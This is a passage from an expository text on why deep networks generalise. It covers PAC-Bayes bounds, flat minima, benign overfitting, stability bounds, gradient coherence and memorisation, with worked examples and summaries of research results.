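The left side is the average expected error of networks drawn at random from $Q$, and the first term on the right is their average training error. The prior $Q_0$ is a distribution over networks fixed before seeing the data, and $Q$ may depend on the data in any way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(f)/Q_0(f)\big)$ over networks drawn from $Q$, and it measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. It is zero if $Q = Q_0$, in which case the data had no influence on the choice of network. The last logarithm is negligible, at about 9 for 55,000 examples and 95% confidence.

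Suppose the prior is uniform over a million functions. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8. If a thousand of them fit the data equally well and $Q$ is uniform over those, the divergence is only $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. A solution among many equally good ones therefore gets a better bound than an isolated one.

### Non-vacuous bounds on MNIST

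Dziugaite and Roy applied this to MNIST in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They divided the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained multilayer perceptrons on 55,000 images with stochastic gradient descent. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. $Q$ was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.

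They then ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the centre and the variances of $Q$. More noise in the weights brings $Q$ closer to the prior but raises the training error, and minimising the bound balances these two effects. The resulting classifier draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error of trained network | Test error with random weights from $Q$ | PAC-Bayes bound |
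|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

For the first network, the divergence was 5,144, and the square-root formula would give a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy used a form of the theorem that gives a tighter bound when the training error is close to zero.

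These bounds pass the first two of the four tests for an explanation, because they are non-vacuous and they separate real labels from random ones, for which the divergence was 201,131. They track changes in the network less well. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error but the second-highest bound.

The bound also doesn't apply directly to the network people use. It covers a version with noisy weights, which makes about twice as many errors as the original. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original's error by adding the rate at which the two classifiers disagree, which they estimate from additional unlabelled images. This gives a valid guarantee, but the theory doesn't explain why the two classifiers agree as often as they do.

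### Flat minima and rescaling

Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. This is a version of an idea Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. At such a flat minimum, the weights can be rounded coarsely without harm, so they can be described briefly, which leaves little room for memorising chance features of the data. Keskar and colleagues later found that networks trained with large batches tend to end at sharper minima and generalise worse.

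Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, examined three ways of making flatness precise:

- the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value;
- the curvature of the loss, usually the largest eigenvalue or the trace of its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian;
- the largest rise in loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss there.

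All three fail for ReLU networks, because multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The smallest possible two-layer network is enough to show the effect. It computes $f(x)=\theta_2\max(\theta_1x,0)$, and we train it on one example, $x=1$ with target 1, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$ for positive weights. Compare two solutions with zero loss:

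| | $\theta_1=1,\ \theta_2=1$ | $\theta_1=0.1,\ \theta_2=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $\max(x,0)$ | $\max(x,0)$ |
| Hessian | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}100&1\\1&0.01\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to $\theta_1$ | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The second solution is fifty times as sharp, measured by the largest eigenvalue, and the same small change to the first weight raises its loss a hundred times as much. Yet the two networks give identical predictions on every input, so their generalisation gaps are identical too. By making $\theta_1$ smaller still while keeping $\theta_1\theta_2=1$, we can make the curvature as large as we like. The volume measure also fails, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. The zero-loss solutions form the infinitely long curve $\theta_1\theta_2=1$, and the strip of low loss around it has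 infinite area.

Dinh and colleagues prove these results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and extend them to deeper ones. They found no such problem with a variant of sharpness that measures the largest rise in loss only within a random subspace of the weights. They also point out that measuring how sharply predictions change with the input has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how the inputs are scaled beforehand.

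Flatness may still correlate with good generalisation among the networks that people train. In the small example, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ constant, so training that starts with two nearly equal weights ends near the flatter solution. But flatness can't by itself cause good generalisation if we can remove it without changing any prediction. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) supports this with experiments on synthetic tasks where both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

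PAC-Bayes bounds partly share this problem. Rescaling the prior and $Q$ together leaves their divergence unchanged, but the prior stays fixed while training moves $Q$. With a prior centred on zero, the solution $(0.1, 10)$ is about seven times as far from the centre as $(1,1)$ and gets a worse bound, even though both compute the same function.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, prove that one can treat all weight settings that differ only by rescaling as a single point and compute the divergence between the merged distributions. This divergence is never larger than the ordinary one, but it involves products of random weights along every path through the network, and they have no practical way to compute it. Instead they search for the rescalings of $Q$ and the prior that minimise the ordinary divergence, which gives a value between the merged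 divergence and the ordinary divergence without rescaling.

They tried this on perceptrons for MNIST and on a convolutional network with 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its earlier value and the bound to about half, and some bounds dropped from above 100% to below it. This is an improvement, but a bound that was several times the true error is still too high after halving.

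### How a linear model can absorb noise harmlessly

The size of the weights is another possible basis for preference, and there is a detailed theory of when it works for linear regression. When a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from zero ends at the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the data exactly. This is because each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, and the shortest solution is the only exact fit built entirely from such combinations.

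Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when this solution predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule even though it also fits the noise in the labels. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first $k$:

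$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If they are unequal, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the first $k$ for which $r_k$ exceeds a certain constant times the number of examples $m$. Then the additional error due to label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is, up to constant factors,

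$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{m}+\frac{m}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $m$ examples. The second is small only if there are many more weak directions than examples. To preserve the signal, $r_0$ must also be small compared with $m$.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 that carry all the signal, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001 each. The weak part of every input then has a squared length of about 10. If the label of one training example is off by $\xi$, adding $\xi/10$ times the weak part of that input to the weights makes the prediction match that label exactly. This changes the prediction for a new input by only about $0.001\,\xi$, because the weak parts of two inputs are almost perpendicular, like the noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. All thousand such changes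 together add about 0.1% of the noise variance to the error, which is the term $m/R_{k^*}$. Estimating the ten strong weights adds about another 1%.

With only 10,000 weak directions of the same total variance, the corrections would add about 10%. If the million weak directions were a hundred times as strong, they would absorb about half the signal along with the noise. The weights that store the noise also make the model easy to disturb deliberately. They form a vector of length $10\sigma$, so moving an input by 0.1 in the vector's direction changes the prediction by $\sigma$.

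Real data may not have the required shape. Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting is possible only for a narrow range of decay rates when the inputs have infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance. For example, if the variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, then $\alpha$ must be exactly 1 and $\beta$ greater than 1. The range is much wider if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and the inputs have a little noise in every direction.

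The measure of length also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) recovers the same conditions for ordinary length, namely that the total weak variance is much smaller than $m$, and $m$ is much smaller than the number of weak directions. In the example these quantities are 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, in some regimes favours solutions whose largest weight is small. For these solutions, the sufficient condition is that the variance in each weak direction, multiplied by the square of the number of weak directions, is much smaller than $m$. Here the product is 10 million, far larger than $m$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the same data.

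Whether a preference for small weights helps depends on the data. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours solutions with few non-zero weights, which many people would call the simplest. Earlier work found benign overfitting with this preference for Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir prove that for inputs whose entries take only two opposite values, the excess error can grow at least in proportion to $\ln m$.

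### The case for a built-in preference for simplicity

Many researchers think that training a deep network similarly tends to find simple functions among all those that fit the data, and that simple functions predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe several versions of this view. Belkin's guiding principle is to choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. Wilson, in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025), argues that benign overfitting requires only a flexible class of functions, a loss that penalises poor fit and a preference for simple solutions. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), also attribute generalisation to a preference for functions of low Kolmogorov complexity.

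A single artificial neuron illustrates how such a preference could exist before training. Suppose the neuron has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{128}$ functions from seven such inputs to 0 or 1. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability 1 in 128, and the neuron then outputs 0 for every input. This constant function, one of the simplest possible, therefore has a probability of at least 1 in 128, compared with 1 in $2^{128}$ if all the functions were equally likely.

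PAC-Bayes theory can turn such a preference into a guarantee. Let the prior $Q_0$ be the distribution of randomly chosen weights, and let $Q$ be the same distribution restricted to networks that fit every training label. If random weights fit the labels with probability $p$, the divergence is exactly $\ln(1/p)$, and the sharper form of the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(f)\big]\;\le\;1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}\Big)$$

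For 50,000 images in two classes, a bound of 10% requires $p$, the probability of fitting the labels, to be at least about $10^{-2280}$. This is far greater than the probability of fitting a typical random labelling, which is at most about $10^{-15{,}051}$ because there are $2^{50{,}000}$ ways to label the images. For such a labelling, the bound is about 50%, the error rate of guessing. Valle-Pérez and Louis also base their bounds on distributions over functions. This approach is attractive because the number of weights does not appear in the bound.

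The argument covers networks drawn at random from those that fit. Applying it to trained networks also requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent finds much the same functions as a random draw would. There is some evidence that the puzzle doesn't depend on gradient descent on network weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label experiments with Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to functions directly. These models can also fit random labels, yet they strongly favour simple solutions.

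This view also accounts for double descent, in which test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the model grows larger. Enlarging a class of functions only adds candidates, so the simplest one that fits the data is at least as simple as before. Wilson supports this view with a bound of the same kind as the one with unequal shares, in which a function's share depends on the length of its shortest description. He argues that existing theory already covers the behaviour that people find mysterious.

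### Simple classes and simple networks

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account changes the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems depend on the capacity of a class, not on whether its individual functions are simple. A small class of very complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of straight lines. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, but the class has infinite VC dimension.

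In the newer accounts, an individual network is simple if it has small weights, varies smoothly or has a short description. All of these properties depend on a choice of language or parameters, much as flatness depends on the scaling of the weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property of a single model to good generalisation. In their view, the newer accounts appeal to simplicity where earlier ones relied on a theorem, and this makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

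The linear theory mostly supports them. One theorem links small weights to low error, but only for inputs with the right covariance. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves a version of it by first showing that some exact fit has a weight vector of length at most $B$, and then bounding the error of the whole class of exact fits within that length.

The objection is harder to apply to PAC-Bayes bounds. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the versions for compressed networks are tight only if the prior happens to favour models that fit the data, so the connection to generalisation depends on an assumption about the learning problem. This is correct if the aim is to predict success in advance. But once a network has been trained, one can calculate the divergence, as Dziugaite and Roy did, and the bound then holds for any data distribution. Similarly, in classical theory a small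 class guarantees a small generalisation gap, but whether any model in the class fits the data well depends on the learning problem.

PAC-Bayes supplies a theorem about particular networks, or at least about small neighbourhoods of them. Its guarantee is stronger when the prior gives high probability to functions that turn out to fit the data, whether or not those functions are simple. We could swap the prior probabilities of a constant function and a wildly irregular one, and the theorem would still hold. It therefore doesn't explain why the functions that networks are biased towards so often fit photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who argue that the bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. If so, the explanation lies in a match between networks and certain kinds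 of data rather than in a general principle of simplicity.

PAC-Bayes also works poorly for benign overfitting, in which a network fits wrong labels but still predicts well on new data. Suppose that 20% of two-class labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. A network that fits all its training labels could still have an expected error close to 20%, the lowest possible. But there are so many possible patterns of wrong labels that no prior can give them all a high probability, and for a typical pattern the probability $p$ is at most about $e^{-0.5m}$. The formula for randomly drawn networks then gives a bound of at least 39%. A bound for a noisier network that ignores the wrong labels might be lower, but it would apply to a network that doesn't fit the training data.

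Some of the remaining looseness may come from measuring distance between weights. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a network's final layer is much more sensitive to noise in the weights than its representation, the values in the last hidden layer. Their bound uses the representation instead of the weights. They hold out a fifth of the training data, train on the rest, and classify each held-out image by its nearest neighbours in the representation. The bound adds this classifier's error, its disagreement with the network, and the network's disagreement with one trained on all the data. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the total came within 8.0 percentage points of the test error.

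This bound, like the one Kawaguchi and colleagues derive from held-out data, does not explain why the error is low. A separate experiment by Göring and colleagues comes closer to identifying a cause. When they destroyed the grouping of images by class in the representation, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised.

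## Stability: how much one training example matters

Stability bounds are based on the learning algorithm, whereas capacity and PAC-Bayes bounds start from a set of functions and count or rank its members. If training without a particular image would have produced almost the same network, then the network's low loss on that image can't be due mainly to training on it, and the network should do about as well on a new image.

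### Uniform stability

Let $A(S)$ be the function that algorithm $A$ returns for the training set $S$, and let $z$ stand for an input together with its label. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define $A$ as $\kappa$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}(A(S);z)-\mathcal{L}(A(S');z)\big]\;\le\;\kappa$$

for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example. The average is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the initial weights. The smallest $\kappa$ that works is the algorithm's stability constant.

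Uniform stability concerns what happens at a fixed test input when the training set changes and the network is retrained, whereas adversarial sensitivity concerns what happens when the test input changes and the network stays the same. Neither property implies anything about the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same adversarially sensitive network has $\kappa=0$. Another algorithm might count the positive labels in $S$ and return a constant classifier, positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. No change to an input can alter that classifier's predictions, but changing one training label reverses all of them, so $\kappa=1$. Adversarial examples are therefore not evidence that deep learning is unstable, and a proof of stability would not rule them out.

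Stability also limits only the generalisation gap. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, point out that a constant predictor is perfectly stable but useless.

### How small the constant must be

On average over training sets, the gap is at most $\kappa$. A guarantee for the particular training set at hand is harder to get, and Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the classical one in 2002. In the form that Kawaguchi and colleagues give, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

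$$\mathrm{err}_P(A(S))\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(A(S))+2\kappa+(4m\kappa+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $m = 50{,}000$ training examples and 95% confidence, a stability constant of $1/m$ limits the generalisation gap to 2.7 percentage points, while a constant of $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.0045, limits it only to about 490 percentage points.

Replacing one training example changes the gap by at most $2\kappa+1/m$. Because the $m$ examples are independent, their effects partly cancel, but the gap can stray from its average by about $\sqrt m$ times this amount. The bound therefore contains a term of order $\kappa\sqrt m$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ if $\kappa$ is of order $1/m$ but doesn't shrink if $\kappa$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

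Unfortunately, $1/\sqrt m$ is where some well-understood algorithms work best. One can make them more stable with stronger regularisation or smaller steps, but this raises the training error, and the best balance for general convex problems has $\kappa$ of about $1/\sqrt m$. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, and again Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, improved the bound for such cases. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, the results compare as follows:

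| Result | Bound on the gap | Bound when $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\kappa\sqrt m+1/\sqrt m$ | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $\sqrt\kappa+1/\sqrt m$ | $m^{-1/4}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\kappa(\ln m)^2+1/\sqrt m$ | $(\ln m)^2/\sqrt m$ |

An algorithm with $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$ thus has nearly the same guarantee as one that ignores the data. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy later reduced the logarithmic factors in the bound. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), their bound implies that the gap goes to zero as the training set grows, provided $\kappa$ falls faster than logarithmically. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves a lower bound that matches theirs up to logarithmic factors, which leaves little room for improvement.

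### Stochastic gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent can be uniformly stable. Their proof compares two runs on training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. It assumes that the loss on any example changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, and its gradient by at most $\beta$. A small $\beta$ means a smooth, gently curved loss. The step size at step $t$ is $\alpha_t$.

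Suppose first that the loss is convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. If both runs use the same example at some step, the step can't push them further apart, provided $\alpha_t\le 2/\beta$. With probability $1/m$ the step uses the example that differs, and the distance then grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. Adding this up over $T$ steps, and multiplying by $L$ to turn distance into loss, gives

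$$\kappa\;\le\;\frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

For a constant step size $\alpha$ and $k$ passes over the data, the bound is $2L^2\alpha k$. With $L=1$, ten passes at a step size of 0.001 give a bound of 0.02. If the loss also has a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, each shared step pulls the runs closer together. If the algorithm also keeps the weights within a bounded region, then $\kappa\le 2L^2/(\mu m)$, however long training lasts.

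These are strong results for convex problems because the bounds do not depend on the number of weights $d$. Feldman and Vondrák note that the best uniform convergence bound for several standard problems is worse by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex. A step on a shared example can then multiply the distance between the runs by up to $1+\alpha_t\beta$, and these factors compound. Hardt and colleagues control the growth by requiring step sizes of at most $c/t$ for some constant $c$. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually happens well into the first pass, when the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

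$$\kappa\;\le\;\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{m-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}$$

Ignoring constants, this bound stays below 1 only while $T$ is less than $m^{1+1/(\beta c)}$. If $\beta c=1$, the limit is $m^2$ steps. If $\beta c=10$, it is $m^{1.1}$ steps, or about three passes over 50,000 examples. A more sharply curved loss or larger steps lower the limit further.

The required step sizes are also unusually small, falling to $c/50{,}000$ by the end of one pass over 50,000 examples. If the step size is instead constant, with $\alpha\beta=0.01$, the compounded factor after 5,000 steps is about $4\times10^{21}$. ReLU networks also don't strictly satisfy the smoothness assumption, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on.

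The theorems are consistent with several common training practices. Clipping large gradients lowers $L$, weight decay effectively lowers $\beta$, and dropout shrinks the update from each example, so all three tighten the bounds. But a bound can change in the right direction and still be far too large to explain why a network generalises.

### The objection from random labels

Zhang and colleagues argued that uniform stability can't explain deep learning at all. Their argument has four steps:

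1. The stability constant is a maximum over all training sets, so an algorithm has the same constant whatever labels it receives.
2. Standard networks fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels almost perfectly.
3. If one of these images is missing from the training set, nothing in the remaining data reveals its label, and the network gives that label only about one time in ten.
4. Replacing the image therefore raises the expected loss on it by about 0.9, so the stability constant is at least about 0.9, for real labels too.

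So a bound based on this constant, like a capacity bound, can't fall below about 90 percentage points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also concludes that results based on uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how large deep models generalise.

The first step depends on how the algorithm is defined. An algorithm that stops as soon as it would have fitted the real labels might be more stable, because random labels take longer to fit. But they take longer only by a small constant factor, and the bounds of Hardt and colleagues grow at most in proportion to $T$. If random labels needed three times as many steps, a bound of at least 90% for them would still mean a bound of at least 30% for real labels, given the same step-size schedule, $L$ and $\beta$.

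The objection is sound, and it rules out more than uniform stability. Chakraborty and colleagues study an average-case version that averages the effect over the examples in a data set but still takes the worst data set. They confirm that this is generally a weaker requirement than uniform stability, but it still covers data sets with random labels, where nearly every example matters. A useful definition must also average over the training sets that the real distribution is likely to produce.

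### On-average stability and the gap

On-average stability does this, and a short calculation shows that it equals the expected gap. Draw a training set $S=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ and a separate new example $z_i'$ for each position. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. Since $z_i'$ played no part in training on $S$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(A(S))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(A(S);z_i')\big]$$

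The examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution, so exchanging their names doesn't change the average. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(A(S^{(i)});z_i)]$. Averaging over $i$ and subtracting the training error gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(A(S^{(i)});z_i\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(A(S);z_i\big)\Big]$$

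The right-hand side is the average rise in the loss on a training example when another example replaces it in the training set. No term can exceed $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ bounds the expected gap.

On-average stability passes the random-label test, since it is about 0.9 for random labels and about 0.14 for the Inception network on real ones. It passes because it equals the generalisation gap, so using it to explain why a network generalises is circular. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the weakest form of stability is equivalent to a bound on the gap but has been hard to use. The identity becomes useful only with a separate explanation of why replacing one photograph has so little effect.

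### Gradient coherence

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that the effect of removing a training example depends on how similar its gradient is to those of other examples, an idea developed in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski). An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise its loss fastest, and training moves the weights against the average of these gradients. When many examples have similar gradients, their effects add up, so removing one makes little difference. If the gradients are unrelated, each example makes its own small change to the weights, which disappears when the example is removed.

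Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples, all labelled $1$ or $-1$. In a "real" data set, each input has two non-zero features, both equal to the label. One is non-zero only in that example, and the other is shared by all four. In a "random" data set, the shared feature is always zero.

| | Real | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on the shared feature | 0.8 | 0 |
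| Final weight on each private feature | 0.2 | 1 |
| Output for a new example with label 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output for a training example with label 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for the same example after training without it | 0.75 | 0 |

The model fits both data sets perfectly, but it is stable only on the real one. The private weights alone could have fitted the real data too, but gradient descent relies mostly on the shared weight because the average gradient is four times as large in that direction.

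To measure this in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski divide the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients. They multiply this ratio by the number of examples in the sample to estimate how many examples, including itself, each example helps at a given step. The result is 1 if all the gradients are perpendicular to each other, and the sample size if they are identical.

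They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and on a copy with every image replaced by random noise. In a sample of 50,000 real images, each image helped about 20 others while the loss was falling, with a peak of about 40. For noise images, the figure usually stayed below 5. AlexNet was an exception. Its figure for noise images reached 40 late in training, which was still less than half its peak for real images. The gradients for different noise images were almost perpendicular to one another in AlexNet's first layer, but this was not visible in the average over the whole network.

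These measurements show only correlation, so Chatterjee and Zielinski also changed the training procedure. They split each batch of ImageNet images into three groups and updated each weight using the median of the three group gradients instead of their average. The median discards a change that appears in only one group's gradient.

| Training images | Gap with the average | Gap with the median |
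|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

When half the images were replaced with noise, the median network learned the real images but not the noise. When all of them were replaced, it learned nothing, although the ordinary network memorised everything. This is good evidence that gradients shared by few examples allow a network to memorise noise.

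The median network's result is weaker evidence about why networks predict well. With half the images replaced, the ordinary network had 100% training accuracy and about 23% test accuracy, while the median network had below 50% training accuracy and below 25% test accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank by 51 points almost entirely because the network stopped fitting noise, and its predictions on new images hardly improved. On real images, the median lowered the gap by only 4 points.

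The theory behind the measurements is also weak. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove a bound similar to that of Hardt and colleagues, with an extra factor of $\sqrt{2(1-a)}$ at each step, where $a$ is the coherence ratio. For real images, $a$ peaks at about 40/50,000, or 0.0008. For noise it is about 0.0001, and the difference changes the factor by less than 0.04%. They call the bound extremely loose and use it only qualitatively. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes their earlier description of the connection between coherence and generalisation as "complicated".

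Coherence is also close to a restatement of the generalisation it is meant to explain. The dot product of two examples' gradients measures how much a small step on one lowers the loss on the other, so high coherence among new examples means that each training step generalises. Coherence is still more informative than the on-average identity, because researchers can measure it layer by layer during training and change it. But it does not explain why photographs of different dogs produce similar gradients.

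An experiment by Chatterjee and Zielinski also bears on the preference for simple functions. They separated the ImageNet images that ResNet-50 reliably learns early from those it learns late. If training moved from simpler functions to more complex ones, the early images should lie far from the boundaries between classes, and a network trained on the late images should classify the early ones easily. That network got only 17% of them right, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early images. An image seems to be easy to learn because of what it has in common with the rest of the training set.

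### When memorising an example helps

All of this treats dependence on single examples as a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the most accurate predictions sometimes require it. He defines how far an algorithm memorises the label of a training example as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr\big[A(S)(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[A(S^{\setminus i})(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The average of this quantity is again the expected gap.

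A class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles, and most of them are rare. Some will appear exactly once in a training set of $m$ images. If the network can't infer the label of such an image from the other images, it can fit it only by memorising it. Memorising helps if the subpopulation makes up about $1/m$ of all images, since new members will appear at test time, but not if the image is a one-off outlier. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so to be accurate it has to memorise both.

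Feldman turns this into a theorem about a simplified world of unrelated points, each with a label and an unknown frequency $p$. Every algorithm satisfies

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons it gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p^2(1-p)^{m-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)^{m-1}\big]}$$

The number $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once in $m$ draws. Suppose there are 50,000 points whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the $i$-th most common point having frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and each one the algorithm fails to fit adds about $0.47/m$ to the expected error. Feldman estimates that fitting none of them raises the error by about 7 percentage points, when the lowest possible error is about 15% for ten classes.

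Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on real images. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, then compared the networks that had seen an image with those that hadn't, because retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

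They also looked for pairs in which memorising one training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Share of test images in a pair | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, they retrained without the training images in these pairs, which are at most 2% of the data. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. Each memorised image helped with one or a few similar test images and had almost no effect on the rest, as the theory predicts.

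Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. The other pairs, which account for more than 80% of the influences, look alike but mostly come from different series.

The effect is modest, because a network keeps most of its accuracy when the memorised images are removed from its training set. But it does explain why fitting every label can be worthwhile, and why stability is the wrong thing to maximise.

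Enforcing stability can reduce accuracy, as training with differential privacy shows. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect an algorithm's output, and a strong guarantee also keeps $\kappa$ small. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers with private training, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Part of the loss may come from the noise that private training adds rather than from the lack of memorisation. Stability also conflicts with sparseness, since an algorithm that must return sparse solutions can't be uniformly stable.

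*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's account, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can harm accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets.

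## Sparseness: how briefly a trained network can be described

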